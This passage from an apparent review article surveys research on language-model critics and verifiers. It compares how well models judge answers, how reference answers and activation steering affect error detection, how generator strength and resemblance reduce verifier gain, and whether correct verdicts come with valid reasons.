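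On the medium problems, Qwen3-32B would apparently have done better by ignoring the solution's reasoning and just comparing its own final answer with the solution's. The calculation assumes that the critic is equally likely to solve a problem whichever answer it is judging, and the scores are rounded, so the five-point shortfall is uncertain. The easiest problems also suggest that critics don't fully use their problem-solving ability. A critic that solves nearly all of them could score close to 100% by comparing answers, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B scored ten points apart, so at least one of them was not making full use of what it could solve.

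A critic that judges answers by comparing them with its own can also score below chance. Suppose a multiple-choice question has three options, A is correct, and the critic chooses B. It rejects every correct answer, and among the wrong answers it accepts B and rejects C. If generators choose B and C equally often, the critic detects half of the errors, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, it would reject eight of the nine wrong answers and score 44%. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on their hard logic and science problems, which have only a few options, but not in mathematics or on the college questions, most of which have ten.

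Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning switched on accepted more correct answers on easier problems, as the other critics did, but unlike the others, they also caught more errors on those problems. Longer reasoning may help a critic use its ability to solve the problem, though two models from one family are weak evidence.

### Checking proofs that have no final answer

On Hard2Verify, critics can seldom compare final answers, and the weak ones accepted almost every step. Pandit and colleagues observe that the critics' ranking roughly matches their ability to solve very hard mathematics problems. They suggest that a critic may need a certain level of solving ability before it can check proofs at all. Consistent with this, the three models that wrote the solutions ranked in the same order at writing fully correct solutions and at critiquing, with GPT-5 first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and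 Claude Sonnet 4 third.

Pandit and colleagues also had these three models judge their own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it later judged correctly. The models nearly always did better at judging. The researchers conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it, so a critic may not need to be as capable as the generator.

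However, a critic can easily outscore the generator in this comparison. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, a critic that accepts every step will judge six of them correctly, matching the generator's score without checking anything. It scores higher than the generator if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. On a solution with half its steps wrong, a critic with Claude Sonnet 4's overall rates (97.5% of correct steps accepted, 43.7% of wrong ones rejected) would judge about 71% of the steps correctly but miss most of the errors.

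### What a correlation across models leaves open

The correlations are useful for choosing a critic, at least for problems of medium difficulty, but they do not show that solving skill causes critique skill. More parameters, better data and newer training methods could improve both. The 15 models in Zhou and colleagues' study are also not independent cases, since 14 come from four families and models in a family share much of their training.

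Memorisation could produce the same correlation, since all 12 benchmarks are public and a memorised answer helps with both solving and critique. Better critique skill could also lead to better problem-solving, because a reasoning model checks its own work as it goes and should solve more problems if it is better at noticing mistakes.

The most direct way to separate these possibilities is to keep the critic the same and change one thing about it or its input.

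### Giving the critic the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, changed the information given to the critic. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Forty came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a test for chatbots. Experts wrote the other 160, which cover business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts were unsure or reached no consensus.

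Five of the models then judged the answers. Krumdick and colleagues measured their agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce. They also split the questions according to whether the critic had answered them correctly itself. These are the results for four of the critics when they judged one answer at a time:

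| Critic | Questions it got right, no reference answer | Questions it got wrong, no reference answer | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Without a reference answer, three of the critics agreed with the analysts much less on questions that the critics themselves had answered incorrectly. The exception was Yi, which agreed poorly with the analysts whether or not it had answered correctly. The drop in agreement could be even larger when critics chose the better of two answers. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.78 on the questions it could answer and 0.14 on the others.

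An overall score can hide this weakness. GPT-4o's kappa without a reference is 0.48 over all questions, higher than on either group separately. This can happen because the questions GPT-4o gets wrong tend to be hard for other models too. A critic that accepted most answers to easy questions and rejected most answers to hard ones would often agree with the analysts, even if it could not tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

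The split by itself shows only another correlation, since the questions a critic gets wrong are usually harder to judge. On those questions, the critic also has to judge its own wrong answers, which Krumdick and colleagues found critics were too ready to accept. Supplying reference answers gives better evidence, because it changes what the critic knows while the critic and the questions stay the same. An expert's answer raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.21 to 0.67 on the questions it had got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the analysts better when given expert answers than GPT-4o did when given its own answers.

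Incorrect references had the opposite effect. When Krumdick and colleagues edited the expert answers to make them wrong but similar in style, critics rejected many correct answers. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect. GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct worked about as well as the experts' answers, so a reference had to be correct but did not have to come from an expert. These results support Zhou and colleagues' explanation that critics reject correct work when their own solution is wrong.

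Wrong references are also a practical problem. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues checked were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference answer contains a sign error that gives an area of zero, and it wrongly states that there is no triangle.

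This experiment shows that knowing the answer improves a critic's verdicts, but training a model to solve more problems might not improve them as much, since the critic would still have to work out the answer and then use it. Even with an expert's answer in the prompt, the critics in the table reached a kappa of only 0.57 to 0.72 on the questions they had got wrong. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from inconsistent grading by the analysts, since all three gave the same grade in only 54% of cases.

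### Strengthening error detection inside the model

If critique is partly a separate skill, it should be possible to change it without changing how well a model solves problems. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen3-4B and the three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The researchers planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In one case the error led the 32-billion-parameter model to end its reasoning with $20, but it then gave the correct final answer, $18. On grade-school problems, the three models trained on R1's reasoning recovered in this way 55% to 78% of the time, without mentioning the error. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error openly in its reasoning.

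Models also recovered on new problems that had never been public, so memorised answers cannot explain every recovery. They sometimes recovered even when the researchers hid the question, so they were not always ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again from scratch.

On the original grade-school problems, the published figures imply that the four models recovered in only 5% to 11% of the cases in which their own reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. This fits the view that critique skill depends on problem-solving skill. The models can solve most of these problems, so they can usually repair a planted error, but their own mistakes occur on problems that are hard for them. A planted arithmetic slip is also easier to notice than many natural errors.

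To find what changes inside a model when it recovers from an error, the researchers compared two runs on each of 1,000 questions. One had correct reasoning, the other had a planted error, and both ended in the correct answer. While the model wrote each answer, the researchers recorded its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. They then subtracted the average activations of the ordinary runs from those of the recoveries. The result is a direction in activation space, which the researchers call the critique vector. When they translated this vector into the words it makes more likely, the top results included "Wait", "Nope", "wrongly" and "however".

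Adding the vector to a model's activations while it looked for the first error in a solution raised the accuracy of all four models on flawed ProcessBench solutions by about five percentage points. Subtracting the vector lowered their accuracy. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers other kinds of reasoning, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52% to 56%. The vector also made Qwen3-4B somewhat more likely to object to correct solutions, but this effect was small and appeared in only a few of the tests. The gain therefore probably did not come only from a greater readiness to object.

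The paper also reports how the vector affected problem-solving on four mathematics benchmarks. Adding it raised accuracy in only seven of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two, although the paper calls the gains consistent. Two of the benchmarks have just 30 questions each, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The best evidence that critique skill can improve without problem-solving skill comes from the 8-billion-parameter model, which got better at locating errors while its accuracy stayed the same on all four mathematics benchmarks.

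Subtracting the vector had a clearer effect on solving, lowering accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations. This is consistent with reasoning models relying on catching their own mistakes. If they do, part of the correlation between the two skills comes from critique helping models solve problems. But changing a network's activations can also harm its performance for reasons unrelated to error detection.

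## How the author of the errors changes the score

A critic's score depends partly on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge mathematics solutions from 15 generators. Using the same prompt, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. An error detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which generator wrote the solutions.

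### The early grids

In 2023, Luo and colleagues had PaLM 2 models of different sizes judge answers generated by PaLM 2 models of different sizes. The generators included the two smallest models, whose answers were too poor to include in Google CriticBench itself. Their grid shows each critic's accuracy on each generator's answers, with self-critique on the diagonal. Larger critics were generally good at judging answers from smaller generators, which Luo and colleagues attributed to smaller models making more obvious mistakes.

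For each question, Luo and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect answer from a generator, so a critic can't raise its score by favouring one verdict. But the questions differ between generators, because each generator's set leaves out any question it never got wrong. The sets for large generators therefore contain harder questions, and critics may do worse on their answers for that reason alone.

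Lin and colleagues used generators from several families. Stronger critics did better overall, and answers from weaker generators were easier to judge. But some weak critics judged a strong model's answers about as well as the strong model itself did, and some did better. UltraCM, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on written critiques, scored close to GPT-4 when both judged GPT-4's answers.

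Critics score higher on weak generators' answers partly because error-class F1 rises with the share of wrong answers. This makes those answers look easier to judge than they are. GPT-4 solves about 74% of the questions in Tsinghua CriticBench and LLaMA-2-7B about 32%. If about 26% of GPT-4's answers in the benchmark are wrong and about 68% of LLaMA-2-7B's, a critic that marks every answer wrong would score 41 on GPT-4's answers and 81 on LLaMA-2-7B's.

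Comparing a weak critic with GPT-4 on GPT-4's answers is safer, because both critics judge the same mix of right and wrong answers. But a critic can also raise its F1 by flagging answers more readily. If GPT-4 accepts its own answers too readily, a weak critic could match its score without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A grid on matched problems

Zhou and colleagues avoided both difficulties. They reported the error detection rate and the acceptance rate separately, so the share of wrong answers doesn't affect the results. They also measured error detection only on problems that all 15 generators got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, they took one wrong answer from each generator and averaged the results over eight random draws.

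Nearly all 15 critics detected a smaller share of errors as the generators got stronger, in mathematics, the college subjects, and the logic and science problems. Acceptance rates, mostly above 70% to begin with, rose slightly and approached 100% for the strongest generators. A critic therefore tends to accept a strong generator's answers whether they are right or wrong.

The decline also appeared with other prompts, including one with instructions to solve the problem first and use that solution as a reference. It held for Qwen3-235B, and for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning on, although the reasoning critics' detection rates seem to have fallen less.

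The drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect of the author model's strength alone. Qwen3-32B is stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, but it also comes from the same developer as the critic, and models are worse at judging answers that resemble their own. Strength must still matter, since nearly all the critics show the drop and most of them are not Qwen models.

Mistakes in the answer keys could exaggerate the decline too. If the key to a problem is wrong, every generator appears to fail on it, so the problem passes the filter. A strong generator's "errors" on that problem are mostly correct answers, which a good critic accepts. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to avoid misreading answers, but those checks can't correct a wrong key.

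Qwen2.5-72B's score for locating the first error falls from 58.5 on ProcessBench to 16.4 on Hard2Verify. This may be partly because stronger models generated the solutions in Hard2Verify, but its problems are also harder.

### Why a strong generator's errors are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with one problem and one critic. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Of the 36 possible pairs, one has two 2s and 25 have two odd primes. These 26 pairs have even sums, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

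Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated the correct answer, 13/18, and rejected the solution.

GPT-4o made its mistake near the start, where it wrote that both numbers must be odd, although 2 + 2 is also even. The rest of its solution followed consistently from that mistake to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution as logically sound, even though it had found the right answer when judging Llama's attempt at the same question.

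A reader can catch Llama's error from the text alone, because two statements in the solution contradict each other. The reader has to think of a case that the solution does not cover to catch GPT-4o's error.

To see how general this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors became less common as generators got stronger. However, the count relies on the judgement of GPT-4.1 mini alone, which may overlook more errors in fluent answers and so make the trend look steeper than it is.

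Strong generators' errors may also be harder to find because critics are more likely to share them. A critic that solves the problem and compares answers misses an error whenever it makes the same one. Weak generators make many different mistakes, so their wrong answers seldom match the critic's. The few mistakes a strong generator makes are more likely to be ones that are easy to make on that problem, and the critic may make them too.

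*CriticEval* gives a similar picture for answers sorted by quality instead of by author. Human annotators divided the errors into three kinds. Obvious errors are easy to find and fix. Complex errors are hard to fix, whether or not they are easy to find. Subtle errors are hard to find but usually easier to fix than complex ones. The last two columns of the table show how well critics did on average:

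| Quality of answer | Obvious errors (%) | Complex errors (%) | Subtle errors (%) | Written feedback (1–10) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.68 | 16.46 | 8.86 | 5.14 | 21.93 |
| Medium | 29.48 | 45.51 | 25.00 | 4.76 | 23.10 |
| High | 20.42 | 31.69 | 47.89 | 4.66 | 20.62 |

Errors are mostly obvious in poor answers and mostly subtle or complex in good ones. Because "subtle" is defined as hard to find, this difference alone doesn't prove that critics have more trouble with good answers. The feedback scores are separate evidence, and they are only about half a point lower for good answers on a ten-point scale.

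The correlations barely change, and they are highest for medium-quality answers. *CriticEval* attributes this to humans rating low-quality answers close to 1 while the critics gave them higher ratings. Higher ratings alone can't lower a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the ratings, but if nearly all the human ratings are close to 1, there is little order for a critic to reproduce.

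The gap in quality matters more when a critic compares two answers. Critics chose the better answer in both presentation orders for 39.73% of pairs with a low- and a high-quality answer, but for only 29.80% of pairs with a medium- and a high-quality answer.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined how the relationship between critic and generator affects critique. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine data sets. They generated three of the data sets themselves: Sudoku grids, logic formulas to satisfy, and matrix multiplications. The other six cover grade-school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and college questions in the sciences and social sciences.

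The main comparison uses 21 post-trained models. Four are Qwen-based models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, and the rest are from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families.

Lu and colleagues wanted to know how much a critic helps when it acts as a filter. The generator keeps answering a question until the critic accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the critic's precision, which here means the share of accepted answers that are correct. (The precision in error-class F1 instead concerns rejected answers.) They define:

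- Verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Solver accuracy, s, is the share of the generator's answers that are correct. If the critic accepts a share A of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, its precision is sA / (sA + (1 − s)F). F is the false acceptance rate, or 1 minus the error detection rate.

Suppose a critic judges 1,000 answers from each of two generators:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
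|---|---|---|
| Solver accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate for correct answers | 90% | 95% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 80% |
| Correct answers accepted | 540 of 600 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 400 | 80 of 100 |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 81.8% | 91.4% |
| Verifier gain | 21.8 points | 1.4 points |

The critic's verdicts are more accurate on the stronger generator's answers but nearly useless for filtering them. A critic that accepted every answer from that generator would be 90% accurate and have a gain of zero.

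The definition can be rearranged to show what limits the gain:

- Verifier gain = s(1 − s)(A − F) / (sA + (1 − s)F)

The gain is zero if the critic accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones. It can never exceed 1 − s, so a generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. If the critic had kept its first pair of rates (90% and 30%) on the stronger generator's answers, the gain would have been 6.4 points. In this example, most of the fall from 21.8 to 1.4 points comes from the stronger generator making fewer errors, and the rest from the critic's greater leniency.

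Lu and colleagues checked the formula against real filtering with 144 generator-critic pairs. The generator had up to ten attempts at each question, and if the critic rejected them all, the last one counted. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

### Judging oneself, one's family and strangers

Lu and colleagues found that checking answers helped least when models judged their own, somewhat more when they judged those of other models in their family, and most when they judged those of other families. Models that solved more problems tended to give more accurate verdicts, but they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer from other families. They gained no more than weaker solvers from checking their own answers.

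To test whether resemblance matters, the researchers converted the answers of 12 of the smaller models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measured how close each pair of models' answers were. Critics accepted more wrong answers when the generator's answers were more like their own. Across families, greater resemblance also meant a smaller gain. Measuring resemblance by the probability the critic assigned to the generator's text gave the same result across families.

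Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards reasoning like the critic's own. It could also arise because two models trained on similar text may have learned the same false things, and a critic that has learned a wrong answer will accept it no matter who wrote it.

The averages for the different relationships between critic and generator also depend on how strong the generator is. A strong model has fewer errors to remove from its own answers, and those errors are harder to spot. Many of the generators it judges from other families are weaker. A cleaner test would compare a critic's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on answers from an unrelated model that is equally good at the same problems.

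Lu and colleagues' definition of a family may lead them to understate the benefit of using an unrelated critic. They count the R1-trained models as a separate family from Qwen2.5, even though those models started out as Qwen models, so some of the cross-family pairs are closely related models.

Gains also depended on the subject, and in every setting they were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic formulas than for questions that test knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku grid for repeated numbers is easier than filling it in, but a critic that doesn't know a fact has no similarly easy way to check it. Gains were also small for matrix multiplication, since checking a product usually means redoing the calculation.

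### Whether checking one's own work still helps

Lu and colleagues' results appear to conflict with earlier work on self-critique. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's results improve more from filtering its own answers when more computing power was used in pretraining. But in Lu and colleagues' results, the most capable families, Qwen3 and the R1-trained models, gained almost nothing from judging themselves.

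The two studies tested different kinds of models. Song and colleagues used only base models from older families. In the newer study, the older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also gained more from judging themselves than the reasoning models did.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the R1-trained models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this explanation is right, most of the benefit of self-critique is already included in the reasoning models' solving accuracy. A separate check by the same model is likely to miss many of the remaining errors, since its checks during solving missed them too.

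This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the comparison covers only four families, which differ in many other ways. It is better to compare models with their own base versions. Further training reduced the gain from self-critique in both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and made both more likely to accept their own wrong answers. But even after that training, Qwen2.5 hardly ever checks itself while solving, so spontaneous checking can't explain why its gain fell.

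Fewer remaining errors probably explain part of the decline. Training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 for Qwen3, which limits the possible gain. This can't be the whole explanation, because the false acceptance rate also rose, and that rate doesn't depend directly on how many answers are wrong. Either the remaining errors were harder to spot, or the models had become more likely to accept their own answers.

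*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested self-critique in five models with about one to eight billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then judged whether its answer was correct. Phalod took the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence, and measured how often a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one. Random confidence would score 0.5.

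Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that models are poor at judging their own answers to questions that invite misconceptions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.494 on TruthfulQA, no better than chance. That is weak evidence against reasoning training, because the test took the model's verdict from a single word, without letting it first write the chain of thought it was trained to produce.

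On Hard2Verify, some frontier models were more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them. That comparison doesn't show whether a model is worse at judging its own mistakes than another model's.

### When critic and generator improve together

In practice, developers improve critics and generators at the same time, often by training a single model to do both. Google CriticBench reports an encouraging early result on grade-school math. Larger PaLM 2 models were better at judging their own answers, even though the questions they got wrong were harder. This means that their ability to critique improved faster than their errors became harder to detect.

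Newer results from Lu and colleagues are less encouraging. Larger models consistently gave more accurate verdicts and rejected fewer correct answers, but they often accepted more wrong ones. Their accuracy rose because they were better at recognising correct answers. Larger generators also produce mostly correct answers.

In Zhou and colleagues' filtering tests, GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the generators got stronger. Neither critic raised the share of correct answers from a strong generator by more than about ten percentage points. On the logic and science problems, each critic rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more of the correct answers.

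A strong critic is therefore most useful with a weaker generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 10.3 percentage points below Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as its critic scored 95.4%, about the same as GPT-4o solving them alone (95.2%). GPT-4o wrote less than half as many tokens when checking answers (193 on average) as when solving the problems (482).

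In mathematics, however, a critic of the same generation as a strong generator can still help find its errors, even when an older critic no longer can. On Hard2Verify, where frontier models wrote the solutions, 58% of all steps are correct. The published rates imply that 86% of the steps GPT-5 accepts are correct, compared with only 61% of those Qwen2.5-72B accepts, which is barely better than accepting every step.

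A fixed benchmark can't show whether critics are keeping up with newer models, because its solutions always come from the same older ones. The solutions in ProcessBench come from Llama and Qwen models released in 2024 or earlier, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how many of a 2026 model's mistakes a critic would catch.

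## Whether a correct verdict means a useful critique

A critic can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. If it rejected the razor solution because it thought two packs of four make six razors, its verdict would be right, but anyone who followed its advice would add a second mistake. Most benchmarks would still give it full credit. Luo and colleagues assumed that sound reasoning usually accompanies a correct verdict. Lin and colleagues gave more practical reasons for scoring only the verdict: no single standard of quality fits critiques of every kind of task, human grading is expensive, and GPT-4 makes mistakes as a grader.

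### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a correct verdict comes with a good critique. Qwen2.5-72B critiqued solutions to 100 mathematics problems from Tsinghua CriticBench, and graduate students judged the critiques. The model's verdict was right 81.3% of the time, but in about a third of those cases (26.0% of the total) the critique was poor because it missed the real error in a wrong solution or alleged an error in a correct one.

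The students rated 69.9% of all the critiques as good, but that figure is too high. When the verdict was wrong, they marked a critique as poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict, so a critique that consistently praised a wrong solution counted as good.

VerifierBench, the proof-checking test in *AdvancedMathBench*, gives rates for newer models. Experts annotated each whole proof and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. A grading model, gpt-oss-120B, then compared the critics' reasons with the experts' notes. These are the results on invalid proofs:

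| Critic | Rejected (%) | Rejected for the right reasons (%) | Share of rejections with the right reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 73.8 | 53.6 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3 | 55.1 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 78 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2 | 43.0 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 80 |
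| gpt-oss-120B | 38.7 | 32.0 | 83 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 38.7 | 30.7 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 92 |

Most of these critics gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a fifth to a quarter of their correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, but it rejected the fewest invalid proofs. It may have objected only to the clearest errors, which are probably the easiest to explain. GPT-5.5 gave bad reasons more often than Claude Opus 4.8 but identified far more real errors. The grading model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, though it was also grading its own critiques.

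Critics gave better reasons for rejecting circuit code. Mahmud audited all 1,309 correct rejections in RTLReviewBench. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each explanation with the real bug, Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models labelled false. The critics named the real bug in 94% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in all 113 of its correct rejections, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in all 110. The modules are short, with a median of 22 lines, so a critic has fewer places to look than in a long proof.

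Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41%, and it produced nearly half of all the bad explanations in the audit. Its typical response was only 29 tokens long, so some of its explanations were probably too short to name a defect. GPT-4.1 usually finds the bug in a buggy module, even though it also rejects 59% of correct modules for bugs that don't exist. It based only eight or nine of its 112 correct rejections on false claims, so they don't seem to be mere by-products of rejecting almost everything.

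A critic's explanation also doesn't necessarily show how it reached its verdict. Mahmud's critics gave the verdict first and the reason afterwards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classified how models reasoned when they judged debates in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. When Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 122 billion parameters reached a correct verdict, they had essentially always worked through the problem themselves. Even when its verdict was right, the gpt-oss judge tended to take shortcuts once it had seen both sides' opening statements, such as repeating a debater's claim as if it had checked it.

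Training that rewards only the verdict can make the reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found this in reward models, which developers use to judge answers when training other models. Rewarding a model only when both its verdict and its reasons were right raised its score for reasons from 25% to 37%. In the same paper, the score for reasons still clearly separates GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from other models, but verdict accuracy no longer does.

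Rewarding a critic for its reasons may also improve its verdicts. *AdvancedMathBench* trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a critic, and the model rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when rewarded for the verdict alone and 72.1% when also rewarded for its reasons. It accepted about 66% of valid proofs either way. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to a few proofs at most. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) likewise added a check on the critic's analysis so that the critic would invent fewer problems.

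### What critiques do for human evaluators

A person can check and act on a critique more easily than a bare verdict. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques help, using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique correctly gave the setting as the video game Minecraft.

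"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" fine-tuned each model jointly on human examples of five tasks: writing a summary, deciding whether a summary has flaws, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is helpful, and revising the summary. Because the same model did every task, the critic should have the same knowledge as the summariser.

Human labellers then listed all the flaws they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the best model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were major or critical.

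To test whether labellers were just accepting bad critiques, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw, and then had each writer check the flaws that labellers reported. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the reported flaws valid with critiques and 73% without, so the critiques helped labellers find more real flaws without making them much less accurate. The model's critiques were still helpful less often than those written by people.

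Saunders and colleagues compared five models, which they ranked by how well each predicted the human examples instead of by parameter count, because the models had different pre-training data. More capable models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Labellers found fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries free of flaws, compared with more than 30% of the best models'.

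The larger models could also improve their summaries by revising them, with or without a critique, while the smallest models gained little or nothing. Revising from a critique worked better than revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it considered most helpful. Writing several revisions without any critique and picking the best seemed to work at least as well.

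Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models put into words all the flaws they can detect. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries:

- The model picks the summary that it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- The model writes a critique of each summary, and a person picks the summary with the less serious valid criticism.

The second method did worse than the first, even though it had the advantage that a person could discard invalid critiques, and the gap showed no sign of closing as models became more capable. If the critiques had included every flaw the models detected, the second method should have done about as well as the first, so the result suggests that the critiques left some out.

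Saunders and colleagues note another possible explanation, which is that a model might judge a summary by clues that are not themselves flaws, such as a writing style it associates with careless work. The gap also depended on the task. It appeared in a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than the model's own yes-or-no judgment on addition problems and reading comprehension.

### Whether critiques lead to better answers

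A correction offers a test that does not require anyone to grade the critique. *CriticEval* had models revise answers with three kinds of feedback. For mathematics and code, it counted the revised answers that were right or passed their tests. For the other five tasks, GPT-4 rated the revisions from 1 to 10. These are averages over the models tested:

| Feedback | Mathematics and code (% correct) | Other tasks (rating) |
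|---|---|---|
| Human-annotated | 43.66 | 7.12 |
| The model's own | 13.01 | 5.48 |
| None | 14.44 | 5.16 |

Models did slightly worse on mathematics and code with their own feedback than with none, but slightly better on tasks such as translation and summarising. Human feedback helped much more on both kinds of task, but it had an advantage on mathematics and code because GPT-4 drafted it with access to the correct answers, which the models did not have when they wrote their own.

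Human annotators also classified the faults in the models' written critiques. When models judged a single answer, they most often missed errors or failed to give useful suggestions for fixing them. When asked to compare two answers, they most often wrote critiques that lacked any real comparison. Critiques that missed errors or made false claims tended to get the lowest ratings.

Tsinghua CriticBench also scores corrections. The original answers are right 48.37% of the time, so a model can also do harm by changing a correct one. Lin and colleagues ran a second version, called the oracle setting, in which models revised only the wrong answers. The table shows results with worked examples in the prompt, beside the share of questions that each model solved on its own:

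| Model | Correct after revision (%) | Correct in the oracle setting (%) | Solved on its own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 38.51 | 51.87 | 34.22 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 41.67 | 52.34 | 41.67 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 44.84 | 55.66 | 51.53 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 49.78 | 56.16 | 58.43 |
| Mixtral-8×7B-instruct | 51.32 | 56.44 | 60.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.24 | 61.22 | 62.72 |
| GPT-4 | 69.96 | 74.80 | 74.33 |

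Only four of the 15 models improved on the original answers: the two Mixtrals, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other 11 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Without worked examples, only GPT-4 improved on the originals.

Every model improved in the oracle setting, where it revised only wrong answers and so couldn't make a correct one wrong. But a correct verdict often wasn't enough for a model to fix the answer. GPT-4 repaired about half of the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 a quarter and LLaMA-2-7B-chat only 7%.

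Some of these failures were on questions that the model could solve. GPT-3.5 solved 62.72% of the questions on its own, and 48.37% of the questions had a correct original answer, so at least 14.35% were questions it solved whose original answer was wrong. Yet it repaired only 12.85%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers misled the models.

### RealCritic

RealCritic makes the correction the measure of the critique. The critic goes through a solution step by step, stops at the first error, explains it and rewrites the solution from there. Its score is the share of final answers that are right. Tang and colleagues used five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science, with three settings:

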